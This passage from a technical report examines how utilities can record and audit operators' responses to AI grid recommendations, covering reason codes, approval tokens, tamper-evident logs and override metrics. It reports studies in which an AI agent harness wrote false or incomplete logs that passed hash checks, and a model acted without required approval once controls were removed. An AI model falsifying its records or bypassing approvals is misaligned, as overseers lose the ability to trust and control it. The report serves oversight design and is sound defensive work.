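Poor links between datasets limit outside review, as British data shows. NESO, the grid operator, publishes the instructions it gave to power stations and batteries, along with the options it could have used instead. LCP Delta's *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024), which NESO commissioned, describes difficulty connecting the two datasets. The list of alternatives was missing 89 days, and another 101 days appeared incomplete.

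If a utility has to infer some matches, the record should label them as inferred and name the rule used. A reviewer can then leave them out when counting responses, or check them against call recordings.

### Free text, reason codes and spoken notes

Reason codes are faster to enter and easier to count than free text, but they cover only the reasons their designers thought of, while free text can record any reason. A spoken note leaves the operator's hands free and can preserve detail, but it needs transcription. Transcription can confuse words that sound alike, such as "fifteen" and "fifty", so the utility should keep the audio as well as the text.

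Hospitals have tried the first two methods on a large scale in software that warns doctors about the drugs they prescribe. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.23 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors had to choose a reason from a menu, but about four overrides in five had no usable reason. Doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of the overrides and "physician approved override", which merely restates what happened, for 43.3%.

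Free text was even less informative. Doctors entered it for 0.3% of the overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Two pharmacists who checked a sample of 307 overrides against patients' records judged 79% of them appropriate, but the log did little to explain those decisions.

More specific codes seem to help, although the comparison is loose because the settings differ. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%, followed by "will adjust dose as recommended", at 16.9%. Clinicians chose "other" 98 times but typed an explanation in only 18 cases. In six of those, they wrote that another healthcare provider had recommended the drug, which is similar to an operator following a supervisor's instruction.

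A specific reason can still accompany a poor decision, and reviewers judged 158 of those 496 overrides inappropriate. But "will monitor as recommended" is at least a promise that someone can check. If an operator chose "smaller step first, will cut again if needed", a reviewer could check the historian to see whether the flow rose and the command log to see whether the operator acted.

Operators may give better reasons than these doctors did. The Saudi software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, which encourages people to click through them. Operators would have far less to respond to if a tool made ten recommendations a shift, but during a storm their workload could approach the hospital's.

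### Reasons that nobody stated

According to LCP Delta, analysts assigned NESO's reason codes after the event, applying rules to the data to explain why the control room had passed over a cheaper option. An action received the code "Frequency" if it changed output by more than 30 MW, reached its target in under five minutes and stayed there for less than five minutes. The code therefore describes the size and timing of the action, and the engineer may have had another purpose.

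"Zonal Management" covered cases in which different control-room desks handled the chosen unit and the cheaper alternative. Sometimes the engineers had good reason to treat the zones separately, but at other times the desks could not coordinate well enough. Companies also complained that there was no code for limits in the control room's own IT. LCP Delta recommended finer codes that distinguish power system needs from control room limitations.

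NESO now also uses statistics to look for the reasons its control room passes over cheaper units. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* describes tests of whether a suspected cause correlates with how often this happens, and estimates that these decisions cost £2.9 million a month. The tests can reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions, but they can't establish why an engineer made a particular choice. A related NESO project defines a decision as issuing an instruction, which leaves out every decision to do nothing.

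Manual changes to a tool's advice make the tool harder to judge. When engineers in the British control room were adjusting their software's dispatch advice by hand, NESO said this made it difficult to forecast how much dispatch would improve if the advice were better. A record of each adjustment and the reason for it would help separate bad advice from good advice that engineers changed for local reasons.

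For the 14:02 tool, a short list of reasons might include "equipment cannot deliver", "tool has wrong data", "planned work will solve it", "smaller step first", "instructed by another person", "control-room system problem" and "other". Operators should still be able to leave the field blank, because a blank shows that the reason is missing, while a code chosen only to close a window looks like a real reason.

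### Logging during an emergency

Operators can fairly object that filling in a form takes some of their attention away from an overloaded line. NESO's project inferred reasons statistically because there were so many instructions in a shift that more direct methods were "impractical, time intensive and expensive". At PJM, the dispatcher has about two minutes to review a solution, so a note that took 20 seconds to type would use a sixth of that time.

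The objection is decisive against requiring operators to type a reason before they issue a command. It is much weaker against asking them to press a single key afterward, especially if the software fills in the time, account, equipment and the two MW values. The utility can also skip the question when the operator accepts the advice unchanged, and ask for a fuller explanation only when the operator overrides an urgent recommendation.

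One-key codes may still produce careless answers, as the hospital menus did. The remedy is to let the operator leave the reason blank and fill it in once the network is stable, much as the American nuclear rules allow in emergencies.

Hindsight can distort a late explanation. By the end of the shift the operator knows whether the line held, and may sincerely remember being more confident at 14:03 than they were. The record should therefore keep the first code and the later note separately, each with its time of entry, and the note should never replace the code. The end of the shift seems a sensible deadline for the note. Colleagues can remind the operator to complete it but shouldn't write it.

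Spoken notes would work well for some operators, particularly those already on a recorded line. Gaube and colleagues report that air traffic control systems log every action a controller makes, including voice communications with pilots and supervisors. But a controller who tells a pilot to turn left does not have to explain why, so a complete recording can still lack the reason. The operator would have to add a sentence for the record, such as "taking 50 only, switching is due at 14:20".

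### Approvals that create their own record

A utility can avoid some separate logging if taking an action automatically records it. The Greek transmission-network prototype by Mylonas and colleagues does this for actions that need an operator's permission.

When the language model proposes such an action, the software suspends it and issues a single-use approval token. The token works only for one user, one session, one tool and the exact arguments in the proposal, and it expires after 300 seconds by default. The operator must confirm with a deliberate step on the screen, not a reply in the chat. The software then marks the token as used, so that it can't be used again, and carries out the action. It also records rejected and expired tokens in the audit store.

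The software logs the approval and the completed action separately, because an operator can approve an action that then fails. If the 14:02 tool worked this way, a reviewer could tell whether the operator never approved a cut or approved it at 14:03 and then lost the connection to the power station.

Tying approval to exact arguments would also record the change from 80 to 50 MW. A token for an 80 MW cut could not authorise a 50 MW cut, so the tool would need a new proposal and a new token. The audit store would contain an unused approval for 80 MW and a used one for 50 MW. The operator would have to finish within five minutes or request another token, and this could be a nuisance in a busy control room.

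Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times with each of four language models, for 1,416 runs. A test program reconstructed the executed actions from the audit store and compared them with the trace the system returned. No action that needed approval went ahead without it, and all 180 runs that required an approval followed the whole procedure correctly. When the researchers removed the control software, one of the models carried out the action without permission in all 45 runs that should have required approval.

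If all 180 runs were clean, the lower bound on the compliance rate is about 98.35% at 95% confidence. This is the value of *p* at which the chance of 180 clean runs, *p*^180, equals 5%. The calculation treats runs as independent, but many repeated the same task, so Mylonas and colleagues apply such bounds only to their benchmark, not to live operation.

The test program gave the approvals and no working operator took part, so the results don't show whether a tired dispatcher would read a proposal before approving it. The actions that required approval were one simulation of a line outage and two forecasting jobs, none of which switches real equipment. A study with people in a simulated control room is still to come.

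The approval step also cannot verify that a proposal is correct. In a separate set of 590 runs, three proposals named one line when the task required two. The software correctly held them for approval, but if an operator had approved one in a hurry, the log would have accurately recorded a mistaken action. The listed contents of the audit entries include arguments, status, duration and results but not the operator's reason for the decision, so a utility would have to add that field. The approval step covers only actions that go through the tool, so an operator who reads the advice and enters 50 MW directly in SCADA bypasses it.

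### When logging fails

If the server that stores the audit trail fails, a strict design would block every action until the server recovered. This would prevent unrecorded actions, but a line could be damaged while operators waited. Mylonas and colleagues don't specify what their prototype does in this case.

When the software cannot record a decision, it should never block the operator's own commands through SCADA, because the grid may need them immediately and the ordinary command log may still be working. Blocking actions that the AI tool would carry out itself is much easier to defend, as long as the operator can do the same thing by hand. The tool should save each approval before it starts the action, because a crash between the two steps would then leave an approval without an action, which is less troubling than an action with no recorded approval.

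When central logging fails, it is harder to decide whether the tool should keep displaying recommendations. Recommendations that aren't stored may influence decisions without being recorded, but hiding them may deprive the operator of help when it is most needed. A reasonable compromise is to keep a temporary copy on the local machine and show a plain warning that central logging has failed. If the local copy fails too, the utility could hide routine advice but leave urgent warnings visible, and ask the operator to note any response on paper or on a recorded line.

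Gaube and colleagues describe a similar compromise in air traffic control, where basic backup systems have just enough functionality to land all aircraft safely when the main systems are unusable. Controllers are harder to oversee during that time, and different procedures apply. A utility could likewise write its procedure for a logging failure in advance, including who may continue without a complete record and for how long. The audit trail should show when the failure began and ended, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake missing responses for lapses.

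### The response record for 50 MW

With invented details again, the record for the 14:02 case could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Response A-1402-01, to recommendation R-1402-01 | Which advice does this concern? |
| Steps before the decision | Opened "More options" at 14:02:41; no call to the power station | Did the operator look at the alternatives? |
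| Response | Acceptance after a change, at 14:03:25: 50 MW instead of 80 MW | What did the operator decide? |
| People | Decided and entered by the operator at dispatch desk 2, under a personal account | Whose decision was it? |
| Command | SCADA command 88213 at 14:03:26: generator 3 from 310 to 260 MW; equipment confirmed at 14:03:29 | What did the operator send, and did it arrive? |
| Match | Shared identifier | How certain is the link to the command? |
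| Reason at the time | "Planned work will solve it", one key, at 14:03:31 | Why 50 MW? |
| Reason added later | At 14:41: "Crew confirmed the 14:20 switching by phone at 13:55. 50 was enough until then." | What did the operator know? |
| Related evidence | Call recording at 13:55; switching log at 14:20 | Can anyone check the reason? |
| Later events | Generator 3 back to 310 MW at 14:35, marked as ordinary dispatch | Did the operator reverse the decision? |
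| Logging | Normal throughout | Could entries be missing? |

This record adds information missing from the recommendation record. The tool did not account for the 14:20 switching because the schedule was unconfirmed. The operator had apparently confirmed it seven minutes before the advice appeared, and so had a good reason to accept a smaller margin for a short time.

A reviewer can check that account against the 13:55 recording. If it contains the crew's confirmation, the operator knew about the switching before choosing 50 MW, although other considerations may also have played a part. If it doesn't, the one-key code from 14:03:31 still shows that the operator cited planned work before knowing how the afternoon would turn out, but the reviewer would have to ask why the operator believed work was planned.

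## Keeping the records complete, in order and unaltered

A reviewer can rely on the 14:02 records only if all of them reached the archive, their order is clear and nobody has changed them since. Each condition needs its own safeguard, because a method that detects altered records can miss a record that never arrived.

### From the AI server to the archive

Suppose the 14:02 tool runs on a server inside the control network, and the archive is on the business network. The server saves each record to its own disk, then sends it over a one-way link to the archive, where it is stored. An auditor may later ask for a copy.

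The server should save the record before the recommendation appears on the screen, so that a crash can't leave the operator with unrecorded advice. The local copy also acts as a buffer if the link fails. At one 2 MB record every five minutes, a day's records take up 576 MB. If the tool made a recommendation every ten seconds during a storm, it would produce about 17 GB a day, and a server with a small disk might overwrite its oldest records before the link came back.

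The one-way link may be a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction. An attacker on the business network can't use it to reach the control network, but the archive also can't confirm what it has received or ask for a missing record. *Into the Breach*, from the data diode supplier OPSWAT, lists burst traffic as a common problem and says that one-way links need careful buffer sizing to prevent data loss. The server can reduce the risk by sending every record twice, several minutes apart, and keeping its own copy for a few weeks in case staff need to resend it.

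Sequence numbers reveal most records lost between the tool and the archive. If the archive receives records 411, 412 and 414, then 413 was lost. The tool has to assign the number when it creates the recommendation, because if the archive numbered records on arrival, a lost record would leave no gap.

A missing number is visible only once a later one arrives, so the server should also send a heartbeat, a short message every minute that gives the latest number. If the heartbeat gives 414 but the archive ends at 413, record 414 is missing. If the heartbeat stops, the server, the link or the logging software has failed. Without the heartbeat, a failure at 14:00 would look like an afternoon with no recommendations. NERC's CIP-007 standard already requires something similar for security logs on the more important systems. If the equipment is capable of it, it must generate an alert when the utility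 detects that event logging has failed.

| Step | How records are lost | How the utility can detect the loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI server | Crash before saving, full disk, overwritten buffer | Disk alarms; comparison with a separate log of what the screen displayed |
| One-way link | Dropped data, traffic bursts, long outage | Gaps in sequence numbers; heartbeats |
| Archive | Failed migration, early deletion, damaged disk | Regular counts; test restorations from backup |
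| Copy for the auditor | Wrong time zone, a filter that omits some record types | First and last sequence numbers, and the expected total |

### Checking the log against another record

If the tool displays a recommendation without numbering or logging it, the sequence numbers will show no gap. To find such omissions, the utility should check the archive against a record that the tool doesn't write, such as SCADA's command log, and check that record against the archive. If SCADA command 88213 cites recommendation R-1402-01 but the archive has no such recommendation, a record is missing from the archive. If a response record lists a command as sent by the operator but SCADA's log doesn't contain it, either the log is incomplete or the response record is wrong.

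The SCADA command log is a biased check, however, because operators often send no command when they reject a recommendation or let it lapse. Comparing the tool's records with that log would mostly reveal missing acceptances. A tool that lost one record in ten could appear to have lost none if all the lost records were rejections. A separate log on the operator's workstation, listing every recommendation displayed, would also reveal missing rejections and lapses.

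Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a reviewer with only an AI agent's own records can't soundly conclude that every action complied with a policy, so the reviewer also needs a record from another source. The agent's records always fit two possible histories, one in which it did nothing else and one in which it also broke the policy and omitted that action. In one constructed example, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account.

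The proof assumes that the other record is accurate and outside the control of the people who run the agent. At a utility, one team may administer both SCADA and the AI server, which weakens the comparison.

Zhao also describes a case in which an hour of server logs disappears during a storage migration. The reviewer should treat the affected action as undecidable and report the lost log separately. The operator's response at 14:03 would also be undecidable if the archive had lost that hour's response records.

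Legacy equipment limits what the utility can compare. OT Security Notes (2026) reports that many programmable logic controllers (the small computers that run pumps, valves and breakers) can't log at all, that older systems may not support the usual format for sending logs, and that some OT networks have little bandwidth. The utility can instead record traffic at the nearest newer device, such as the gateway that connects a substation to SCADA. That log shows which commands passed through the gateway but not what someone did at the controller's panel.

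### When two timestamps can't establish an order

The AI server and SCADA usually take the time from different clocks. Suppose the AI server's clock can be wrong by up to 0.5 seconds in either direction and SCADA's by up to 1 second. If the AI server logs that the advice appeared at 14:02:09 and SCADA logs a command at 14:02:08, the logged times don't show whether the operator acted before or after the advice appeared. The advice could have appeared as early as 14:02:08.5, and the operator could have sent the command as late as 14:02:09.

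In general, timestamps establish the order of two events only if they differ by more than the sum of the two clock errors. Here they differ by 1 second and the combined error is 1.5 seconds, so the order is uncertain. If both clocks were accurate to 0.01 seconds, a 1-second difference would be more than enough.

Polling creates a different problem. SCADA asks each substation for its readings at intervals, and some systems timestamp a change when the reading arrives, not when the change happened. Suppose, in a variation on the 14:02 case, that line 12 disconnected that afternoon and SCADA's log contained these entries:

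- 14:03:24: line 12 breaker closed
- 14:03:26: operator sends the 50 MW reduction
- 14:03:28: line 12 breaker open

SCADA polls this substation every four seconds, so the breaker opened between 14:03:24 and 14:03:28, ignoring the time the reading took to travel. If the logged times are taken literally, the operator acted in time but the cut was too small. If the breaker opened at 14:03:25, however, the operator was too late, and an 80 MW cut at the same moment would not have saved the line either. Better synchronisation can't settle which happened, because all three times come from the same clock.

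A device that timestamps events at the substation could show whether the breaker opened before the command. Suppose the device, accurate to 0.01 seconds, recorded the breaker opening at 14:03:25.2. That is 0.8 seconds before the command, but SCADA's clock may be wrong by a second, so the order is still uncertain. If the utility had kept SCADA's clock accurate to 0.1 seconds, the combined error would be 0.11 seconds and the reviewer would know that the breaker opened first. Investigators of the 2003 North American blackout faced similar problems on a much larger scale.

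The log should record each timestamp with the clock it came from, that clock's maximum error and the time it was last synchronised. It should also record clock corrections, because setting a clock back two seconds can make an answer appear to precede its question. Sequence numbers show the order of events on one computer, even if its clock is wrong. Across computers, references between records can show the order. If a command contains the identifier R-1402-01, the operator must have sent it after the tool created that identifier, provided nobody could have predicted the identifier.

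### The hash chain

A cryptographic hash function turns a record of any length into a short value that works like a fingerprint. The same record always produces the same value, a change of one digit produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct another record with the same value. A hash chain combines each record with the value before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function and h_i is the resulting value. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0.

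Let r_1 be the 80 MW recommendation, r_2 the operator's 50 MW response and r_3 the reason code. Suppose someone changes 80 to 60 in r_1 to make the operator's response look closer to the advice. When a reviewer recalculates H(h_0, r_1), the result no longer matches the stored h_1. If they also replace h_1, the mismatch moves to h_2, which the server calculated from the old h_1. Removing r_2, or swapping r_2 and r_3, also causes a mismatch.

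*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, combines such a chain with sequence numbers. Its checking program reports the first break and whether it found a missing number, a mismatch with the previous row or a changed row. This would help a utility tell a lost record from an edited one.

The chain contains no secret, though, so a person who controls the whole log can change r_1 and recalculate h_1 and every later value. The new chain is internally valid, and nothing in it shows that another version existed. Cutting records off the end is even easier, because a shortened chain needs no recalculation.

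### Anchors, signatures and Merkle trees

The remedy, called anchoring, is to put a copy of the latest hash value where that person can't change it. If the utility sent the current value to its regulator every hour, a rebuilt chain would not match the regulator's copy. Hash values are commonly only 32 bytes long, and the regulator doesn't need to see the underlying grid data.

The outside party can also be a timestamping service or a public log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain but says these alternatives can provide similar properties under different assumptions about trust. It notes that outsiders must still trust an organisation that runs its own append-only log. A utility with a regulator and access to a timestamping service probably has little need for a blockchain.

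The interval between anchors matters because records added since the last anchor are unprotected. If the utility anchored its log only at midnight, someone could rewrite the operator's 14:03:31 reason code at 17:00 and rebuild the day's chain. An outside timestamp at 14:05 would prove that the code existed by then. Anchoring every five minutes would add little overhead and would fit the pace of control-room decisions much better than anchoring nightly.

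A digital signature adds a secret key, so an outsider who obtains the log can't rebuild it without that key. But someone who controls the AI server may have the key. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, reduce this risk with a key that changes after every entry. The server calculates each new key from the previous one, which it then erases, and the calculation can't be reversed. An attacker who takes over at 15:00 therefore can't forge the 14:02 entry, but can delete it. A trusted machine elsewhere detects the deletion the next time it communicates with the server.

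Schneier and Kelsey describe a version for machines without a network connection, in which a courier carries the setup messages on disks. This could suit an isolated waterworks. But the trusted machine holds the starting key, so its owner could forge the whole log. No method can protect entries that the server writes after an attacker takes control.

An ordinary chain is also slow to check, because linking an old record to today's value means going through every record in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value called the root is left. With four records, the utility can prove that r_2 is in the log by supplying r_2, the hash of r_1, and the combined hash of r_3 and r_4. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with the anchored root.

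Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. In a year of 105,120 recommendations, the proof for one record would need 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events, where a plain chain might need 800 MB. The utility could give a court the 14:02 record and its proof without disclosing the rest of the year. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything an earlier root covered.

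The technique has worked at scale for years. Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees to protect billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). *NovaFabric* (2026) combines a Merkle tree with trusted timestamps for records of AI agents and describes the cryptographic methods as established.

Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. A dishonest log owner could also show different versions to different auditors, so a regulator and an insurer who both receive roots from a utility should compare them.

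### A valid chain can contain false records

None of these methods proves that a record was true when the software wrote it. If a fault makes the tool log 60 MW while the screen shows 80 MW, the chain preserves the incorrect 60 MW figure. It also preserves faulty sensor readings and reason codes that don't match the operator's real reasons.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a hash chain on the logs of an AI coding agent. The researchers added the chain to the agent's harness, the program that runs the agent and writes its log, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's verification.

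False or incomplete records also occur without sabotage. In 19 of 28 runs of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, the records omitted actions that the model had requested, even though the software was running as released. Careful reading is a poor safeguard. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 other records, a panel of human readers noticed 37% of the changes.

A separate recorder did much better. It logged the messages between the harness and the model, and the programs and file changes that followed. The researchers compared this log with the harness's own and detected 64 of 66 alterations in a test whose rules they had set in advance. The comparison raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found genuine omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them.

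In the hardest test, the harness changed a failed result into a passing one before either the model or the log received it. The recorded messages contained the false result, but the test program's exit code (the number a program returns when it finishes) revealed the failure in all 11 runs that had one to hide. For a control room, this suggests recording both what passes between the tool and the screen and what the equipment does. If the tool wrongly reported that generator 3 had dropped to 260 MW, the equipment readings in the historian could show the error.

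These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to utility software. The recorder also omitted some information by design. For example, it captured the exit code of the last program in a run but not the full output.

### Storage for six months and seven years

One recommendation every five minutes adds up to 105,120 a year. At 2 MB each, a year's records take up about 210 GB. The table compares keeping records for six months, the minimum in the EU's AI Act, with keeping them for seven years, which a utility might choose if it expected long disputes.

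| What the utility stores | Six months | Seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 52,560 | 735,840 |
| One copy at 2 MB each | 105 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Three copies at 2 MB each | 315 GB | 4.4 TB |
| One copy at 50 MB each | 2.6 TB | 36.8 TB |

Seven years of 2 MB records would fit on one ordinary hard drive, so disk cost is a weak reason to delete them after six months. The size of each record matters more. The 50 MB row is for records that each contain a full snapshot of the network instead of a reference to a shared one.

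A separate recorder would add to the total storage needed. In the final tests by Dai and colleagues, the recorder's log needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and actually took up 2.78 times as much. At those ratios, the log for seven years of 2 MB records would need another 1.6 to 4.1 TB.

The greater difficulty with long retention is keeping the records readable and safe. Over seven years the utility may replace the archive software, the AI supplier and the encryption keys, and each change can make old records unreadable. The utility also has to protect seven years of sensitive grid data instead of six months.

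A compromise is to keep the recommendation, response, versions and hash values for seven years, and delete the bulky snapshots after six months unless an incident or complaint occurs. But some disputes start after that. A reviewer in year three could see that the tool recommended 80 MW but might not be able to check whether 80 was sensible.

### Who may read, correct or delete a record

The people with most reason to change a record shouldn't be able to do so alone. The following division of rights is an engineering proposal, and a small utility may have to combine some roles:

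| Person | Read | Correct | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Records from their own shifts | Add a note to their own responses | No |
| AI supplier | Technical fields needed for support | Add a note about a known fault | No |
| Archive administrator | Storage status, not contents | No | Expired records only, with a second person's approval |
| Internal auditor | All records | Add findings | No |
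| Outside investigator | Records relevant to the case, with proofs | No | No, but may order the utility to keep records |

Nobody listed in the table can overwrite an entry. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes an append-only log in which a correction is a new event that points to the original. If the 416 MW reading turned out to be 4% too high, an engineer would add the corrected value and leave 416 in place. The log also records refused attempts to see data, so a utility could see who had tried to open records without permission. Fatouros and colleagues designed the system for security teams in finance and have not yet tested it in operation.

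Where possible, they also store references to sensitive evidence instead of copies, so that a stolen log would be less useful for planning an attack on the grid. The log should also hold a hash of each referenced item, so that any later change to the original data can be detected.

A retention policy or data protection law may require a utility to delete records, even from append-only storage. The software in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of expired rows but keeps the rows. The chain covers hashes of the contents, so it still verifies, and the log records the erasure. A reviewer could see that a decision record existed and when the utility erased its contents. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to remove old events under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was removed.

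NERC's *CIP-015-1*, a binding standard on monitoring traffic inside control networks, requires utilities to protect their monitoring data against unauthorised deletion or modification. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2024) cites the risk that attackers will remove evidence of their methods from the devices they break into. Texas RE, which oversees compliance in most of Texas, suggests that utilities consider who has access rights, and it recommends secure backups. The standard doesn't cover AI recommendations, but a utility could apply the same controls to records of them.

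When a supplier stores the records on its own machines, the contract needs to cover them, because the supplier may want to protect its reputation after a serious failure. The utility can ask for a continuous feed of the records, regular anchor values, and a complete copy when the contract ends. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they or an auditor they appoint can obtain it.

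If a utility rewrote its archive, the AI supplier's own copies could also expose the change, provided the supplier had kept them and the two companies weren't acting together. Dai and colleagues retrieved a supplier's copies of 708 calls to its language model, and every one matched the separate recorder's log exactly.

### Calls for real-time, tamper-proof auditing

In an article for the trade publication Utility Dive, Eric Swidey argues that auditing after the fact can't keep up with AI. His example concerns security alerts, not advice to operators. A monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, an AI tool passes 500 to staff, and an auditor later asks why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. By then, the utility may have retrained the model three times. Swidey wants utilities to record each decision as it happens, have a separate system challenge it before it becomes final, and keep logs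 that nobody can change. He founded a company that sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, so he stands to gain if utilities agree.

The utility must record the evidence in real time, because nobody could reliably recover what the display showed at 14:02 or the model's exact inputs a year later. The audit doesn't have to happen in real time. An auditor in 2030 can still examine a decision from 2027 if the utility stored the evidence properly.

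Swidey also makes the legal risk sound more certain than it is. He presents the unexplained dismissals as a compliance gap under CIP-015-1, but under that standard utilities don't have to keep monitoring data that isn't relevant to the anomalous activity they detected. Nor does it expressly require a full explanation for each of the 9,500 dismissals. An auditor could still ask whether the AI tool was a sound method of detection, and a sample of dismissed events would help answer that.

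His second demand would be hard to apply in a control room. A separate system that challenged the 80 MW recommendation might catch an error, but it would delay advice about a line that was already overloaded. If both systems used the same faulty sensor, they would probably give the same wrong answer. Challenging a sample of recommendations afterwards would avoid the delay and still reveal recurring faults.

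Energy Central's *AI Needs a Flight Recorder for the Grid*, a short post on a power industry website, proposes chained logs, outside time anchors, evidence that third parties can check without trusting the operator, and minimal records in place of sensitive raw data. The methods above can provide the first three. Minimal records need care because a reviewer still needs the tool's inputs. The utility could keep those inputs itself and send only their hashes outside.

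The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an aircraft's recorder takes readings from many sensors and doesn't depend on the crew's account, whereas a log that an AI tool chains itself depends on what the tool records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a system for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The system protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives every event.

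The cryptography needs little computing power. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, hundreds of thousands of times the rate of one recommendation every five minutes. The separate recorder, accurate clocks and staff time to investigate gaps are likely to cost far more than the cryptography, and a supplier's promise of "tamper-proof" logs doesn't cover any of them.

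A utility with a limited budget should start with sequence numbers, heartbeats and a regular comparison with the command log, then add a hash chain with outside anchors. It can reserve the separate recorder for tools whose advice could damage equipment or endanger people. Before buying, it can ask the supplier for a test in which someone suppresses one recommendation record, alters another and rebuilds the chain. The system should report both the missing record and the altered one.

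## What override records show about human oversight

Once its archive is reliable, a utility can calculate its override rate, the share of recommendations that operators rejected, changed or reversed. It is hard to judge oversight from this rate alone. A low rate can mean that the tool is accurate or that operators approve everything. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections, which produce a high rate, don't necessarily indicate good oversight.

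### Two operators with the same override rate

Suppose a tool makes the same 1,000 recommendations to two operators, and 50 of them are wrong. Operator A overrides 40 of the wrong ones and 60 of the right ones. Operator B overrides 5 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones. Both accept everything else, and there are no lapses.

| Measure | Calculation | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
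| Override rate | Overrides ÷ all recommendations | 10% | 10% |
| Error-catch rate | Wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all wrong ones | 80% | 10% |
| False-override rate | Right recommendations overridden ÷ all right ones | 6.3% | 10% |
| Override precision | Wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all overrides | 40% | 5% |
| Accepted-error rate | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all accepted | 1.1% | 5% |

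B overrides 10% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice, and could have done equally well by rejecting a random 10% of recommendations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, which separates a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from their general readiness to object. If B started rejecting half of all recommendations at random, the error-catch rate and the false-override rate would both rise to about 50%, but B would be no better at telling wrong advice from right.

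Even A's overrides may not have helped. Suppose A's choice was better than the tool's recommendation whenever the tool was wrong and worse whenever the tool was right. A would then have made 70 poor decisions (10 accepted errors and 60 needless overrides), compared with 50 from accepting every recommendation. A still does better than automatic acceptance if an accepted error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a needless override (60 ÷ 40). For B, the ratio would have to exceed 19 (95 ÷ 5). A ratio above 1.5 is plausible in a control room, where rejecting sound advice may only waste some money but following bad switching advice can injure a repair crew.

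Errors also differ in severity. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the ten errors that A accepted could matter more than the 40 that A caught.

The override rate is most informative when it is very low. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its output. By the same reasoning, the override rate limits the share of errors an operator can have caught. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and an operator overrides 2%, that operator can have caught at most 40% of the errors.

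### The outcome nobody observed

The example assumes that someone knows which 50 recommendations were wrong. Real records rarely show this, because they contain only the outcome of the action the operator took. If the AI recommended cutting generator 3 by 80 MW, but the operator cut it by 50 MW and line 12 held, the historian has no data on what an 80 MW cut would have done.

Comparing many overridden cases with many accepted ones doesn't solve the problem. Operators may override more often during storms, when lines fail more often anyway, which would make overriding look harmful. They may also override when they know something the tool doesn't, such as the 14:20 switching, in which case the line might have been safe whatever they did.

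There may also be more than one right answer. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) call establishing ground truth a major challenge for preventive action on the grid, partly because operators can prevent the same problem in several ways. In the 14:02 case, 80 and 50 MW may both have been acceptable. A reviewer could grade each option as unsafe, safe but costly, or safe and economical, and count only unsafe advice as wrong.

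### Replaying the decision in a simulator

A power-flow simulator calculates the flow on each line from the state of the network. The reviewer loads the snapshot from 14:01:40 and applies the 80 MW cut and the 50 MW cut separately. A water utility can do the same with a hydraulic simulator, comparing pressures and tank levels under two pump settings.

This method assumes that the network model is right, and the tool may use the same model. If cutting the generator by 1 MW lowered the flow on line 12 by 0.30 MW, not the 0.45 MW the model predicts, a 50 MW cut would leave the flow at 401 MW, above the 400 MW limit. A replay using the model would show a safe 393.5 MW. The reviewer can test the model against the action that did happen. If the historian shows that the 50 MW cut lowered the flow by 15 MW when the model predicted 22.5 MW, and nothing else on the network changed, the model is wrong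 for the 80 MW case too.

The replay also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way. After an 80 MW cut, another operator might have raised a different generator, which a simple replay would miss. This assumption becomes weaker the longer the replay runs past the decision.

Wenskovitch and colleagues used a simulator to score an operator's choices in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The operator, who was the only participant, worked through seven emergencies with and without recommendations from an experimental neural network. One score measured how far equipment remained outside its limits, and another measured how much the operator had changed on the grid.

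In one scenario, the participant took 918 seconds with the tool and 468 without it, made more checks with it and trusted it less than the written procedures. Yet the score for changes to the network, where lower is better, fell from 369 without the tool to 201 with it. From an override log alone, the tool would have looked like a hindrance. The improvement is weak evidence for the tool because the participant had already solved the scenario once without it, and repeating the scenario unaided also lowered the score, to 285.

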